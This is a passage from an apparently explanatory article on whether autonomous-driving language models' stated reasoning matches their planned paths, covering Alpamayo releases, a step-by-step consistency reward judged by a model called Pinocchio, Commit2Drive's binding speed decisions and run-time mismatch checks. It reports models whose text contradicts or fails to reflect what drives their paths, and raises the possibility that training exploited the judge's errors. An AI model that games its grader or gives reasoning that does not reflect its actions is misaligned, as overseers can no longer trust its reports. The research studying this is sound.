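The first public weights, from December 2025, did not include the reinforcement learning. Their model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B* (2025), uses the name Alpamayo 1 for the same model. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user dedarrow reported in *Reasoning-Trajectory Misalignment* that the model's text said "nudge left" for a parked car while its path curved right. The user also noted that NVIDIA's FAQ described the release as trained only on examples.

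Alpamayo-1.5, from March 2026, was trained with reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026). NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* attributes part of the model's improvement in "alignment" to reinforcement learning, so the training probably included a consistency reward.

Later papers, including *Commit2Drive*, cite Alpamayo-R1 as a model trained for consistency. This is true of the experiments in NVIDIA's paper but not of the weights that most outside researchers could download. When Manalu and colleagues compared the released versions of Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, therefore, probably only Alpamayo-1.5 had been trained with the reward. Its path depended somewhat more on the meaning of its text, but did not end on the stated side any more often. The models also differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain either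 result.

### Checking every step for contradictions

A planned path can match the last line of the model's reasoning even when the earlier lines make no sense. Foutter and colleagues therefore reward consistency at every step. They present the method as one for robots in general but test it only on driving.

Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, and then outputs a path. A second model, called Pinocchio, checks five links: image to description, description to justification, justification to manoeuvre, manoeuvre to path, and justification directly to path. The last check is meant to catch a path that carries out the named manoeuvre but doesn't fit the reason given for it.

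For each of the five links, Pinocchio estimates the probability that the two parts are consistent. The reward is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so a single contradiction lowers the reward sharply. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is −0.53, but if one of them drops to 0.2, it is −2.03. Another reward is higher for paths closer to the human driver's.

Foutter and colleagues trained several versions on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested them on about 20,000 from Germany. The table shows how often the links were consistent.

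| Training | Path error | All five links | Image to description | Manoeuvre to path | Justification to path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Reward for text that agrees with expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Step-by-step reward | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

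The step-by-step reward gave the most consistent outputs overall, but its path error was about 0.16 metres higher than with training for accurate paths alone. It did less well on the link from image to description, where Pinocchio's judgements are among its least accurate.

Rewarding accurate paths raised full consistency from 27.7 to 43.4 per cent, even though the reward did not depend on the text. Agreement can evidently improve considerably as a side effect of better driving.

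Some of the gain from the step-by-step reward may also come from exploiting the judge's errors, because the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled the examples Pinocchio learned from and judged the final outputs. Its labels seem sound, since they agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87 to 95 per cent of the time, but that still leaves some errors that training could have exploited.

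Foutter and colleagues also had Gemini add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 street images. The step-by-step model's text and path both responded properly in 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and three.

The separate figures for text and path are more informative about dependence. The step-by-step model's path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes (31.8 per cent), but its text did so in only 12 (18.2 per cent). In at least nine scenes, then, the path responded although the text did not, so information about the hazard must have reached the path without going through the text.

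### A decision that the planner has to follow

*Commit2Drive* (November 2026) ties the path to the text through the design of the planner as well as training. The model states one of four speed decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and a target, such as "slow down to 4 metres per second". A lookup table converts this statement into a code for the planner. The code depends only on the decision, the target and the car's current speed, so it can't carry hidden information about the scene the way leaky concept values can.

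The planner still receives other features computed from the images, however, and could rely on those instead. The researchers prove that ordinary training does nothing to discourage this. Let P(*x*, *c*) be the path for scene *x* and stated decision *c*, and let *c*\*(*x*) be the decision the human driver made in that scene. Now define a second planner,

P′(*x*, *c*) = P(*x*, *c*\*(*x*)),

which ignores the decision it receives and works out the driver's decision from the scene. In the training data, *c* always equals *c*\*(*x*). Both planners therefore output the same paths and have the same loss. A red light and brake lights that always occur together cause the same problem for a joint model with two heads.

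The remedy is to train the planner on the same scene with different decisions. For each image, a program keeps the driver's route but changes the speed along it. If the car is travelling at 8 metres per second, the target speed after three seconds is 8 metres per second for "keep speed", 5.6 for "slow down", 9.5 for "accelerate" and 0 for "stop". The program discards versions in which the car would hit another road user or break certain traffic rules, which leaves an average of 2.67 decisions per image. Since the image is the same each time, the planner can fit all the targets only by using the stated decision.

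To test the result, the researchers forced the decision to a different value. The path matched the forced decision in at least 99 per cent of images for each of the four decisions. In MindDrive, the model on which *Commit2Drive* builds, it matched in 27 to 30 per cent. That is close to the rate expected if forcing the decision had no effect, because every path counts as exactly one of the four decisions and would match a forced one about a quarter of the time.

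The stated decision also matched the planned path more often, contradicting it in 1.8 per cent of frames on ten simulated routes, compared with 80.1 per cent for MindDrive. But agreement alone would have been misleading. In a version trained without the extra paths, statement and path still agreed in 75 per cent of frames, yet the path followed forced decisions only 32.4 per cent of the time.

SimLingo, another driving VLA in the comparison, had learned to follow outside instructions and did so 94 to 100 per cent of the time. When the researchers forced its own commentary to state a different decision, its path changed to match only 32 per cent of the time. A model can therefore follow outside instructions reliably and still often fail to act on its own commentary.

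### What the binding covers and what it costs

Only the speed decision is binding. The navigation command determines the route, and the statement doesn't affect steering.

The binding also starts at the decision, so it doesn't cover the reason for it. Before deciding, the model receives short facts from its own object detectors, such as "Traffic light: red, affects ego." If the detectors report a red light for the car's lane, a fixed rule excludes "keep speed" and "accelerate". The model has to learn how to use most other facts. It could be told that a pedestrian is crossing, decide to stop because of brake lights instead, and then carry out the stop exactly as stated. Forcing a decision shows that the path depends on it, but not what the model bases its own decisions on.

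The driving did not get worse. On the 220 routes of the simulator test Bench2Drive, the model scored 78.5 out of 100 and completed 55.9 per cent of the routes successfully. MindDrive's published figures are 78.0 and 55.1, but it scored 73.2 and 46.6 when the researchers ran it on their own computer. SimLingo scored 85.1 with a much looser connection between text and path, but it was trained on different data, so the gap can't be attributed to the binding.

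The statements are still a poor guide to what the car does next. In 52.4 per cent of frames, the stated decision differed from the car's motion over the following two and a half seconds. The model makes a new plan at every step, so a later decision can replace "slow down" before the car has slowed. For SimLingo, whose statements had far less influence on its plans, the two differed in only 19.4 per cent of frames on the same ten routes.

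### When the stated decision is wrong

If the path has to follow the statement, mistakes in the statement carry over into the driving. The researchers measured how often planned paths would have hit recorded traffic within three seconds, first with the correct decision supplied and then with the model's own decision.

| Version | Collisions with the correct decision | Collisions with the model's own decision |
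|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.50% | 1.31% |
| Trained without the extra paths | 1.08% | 1.16% |

With the full model, a correct decision more than halved the collision rate, but the model's own decisions brought it back up to 1.31 per cent. The version that often ignored its decisions did about equally badly either way, so its planner gained little from correct decisions but was also less affected by wrong ones. The difference between 1.31 and 1.16 per cent is small, and the decisions came from an earlier version of the model, so these results don't establish that the binding made driving more dangerous overall.

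One advantage of a binding decision is that a source more reliable than the model can supply it. The researchers added two simple rules, one for red lights and one for imminent collisions, which could override the model's decision. In one run, the planner carried out 7,372 of the 7,375 decisions that the rules issued. The rules were not especially good, and the driving score on the ten routes fell from 53.1 to 51.6.

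### Catching mismatches on the road

A run-time check needs no change to the model. Yu and colleagues built three for Alpamayo-1.5. The simplest is the rebuilt version of NVIDIA's rule. The other two give a judging model the path's coordinates, and one of them also gives it lane information. The judging model rates how well the path fits the text on a scale of 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

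The table gives results for the 100 outputs with reliable text, 26 of which had mismatched paths.

| Evidence | Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | None | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Coordinates | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | Not reported |
| Coordinates and lane | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not reported |
| Coordinates and lane | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
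| Coordinates and lane | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Coordinates and lane | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

The best check caught 81 per cent of the mismatches and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the matching pairs. Its alarms would be less reliable for a model that rarely contradicts itself. If only 5 per cent of plans were mismatched, it would correctly flag about 4 plans in every 100 and wrongly flag about 5, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

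Speed is a bigger obstacle. Alpamayo-1.5 makes a new plan every tenth of a second, and the only judging model that roughly kept up, Jev 1.14, raised false alarms for 22 of the 74 matching pairs. Checking every plan may be unnecessary because successive plans overlap. Yu and colleagues also tried raising an alarm only after two mismatches in a row. With Qwen3.5-4B, this increased the share of alarms that were correct from 58 to 88 per cent but reduced the share of mismatches caught from 88 to 60 per cent.

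These checks test only for agreement, not dependence. They also work best with a design like *Commit2Drive*'s, where a fixed rule can determine which of the four decisions a path follows. A car could then reject any path that contradicts its statement, without using another model as a judge. The researchers mention that such contradictions can be detected, but they did not use a check in their results.

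### Faithful to a false statement

With such a check, the stated speed decision would be faithful by construction, since the car could not carry out a plan that contradicted it. The decision could still be wrong for the street. In MindDrive, where the stated decision and the planned path often conflict, the researchers compared both with what the human driver did. The statement was wrong in 71 per cent of the conflicts and the path in 13 per cent. Forcing the path to match the statement would have made the explanation more faithful but the driving worse.

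Freely written reasons carry the same risk. Of the 50 Alpamayo-1.5 texts that Yu and colleagues counted as unreliable, 43 contained a claim that the images did not support. Texts about lane changes were particularly poor, with only 16 of 42 judged reliable. A planner bound to its text would have followed one text's instruction to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane, and another's to nudge left to overtake while a car was coming the other way.
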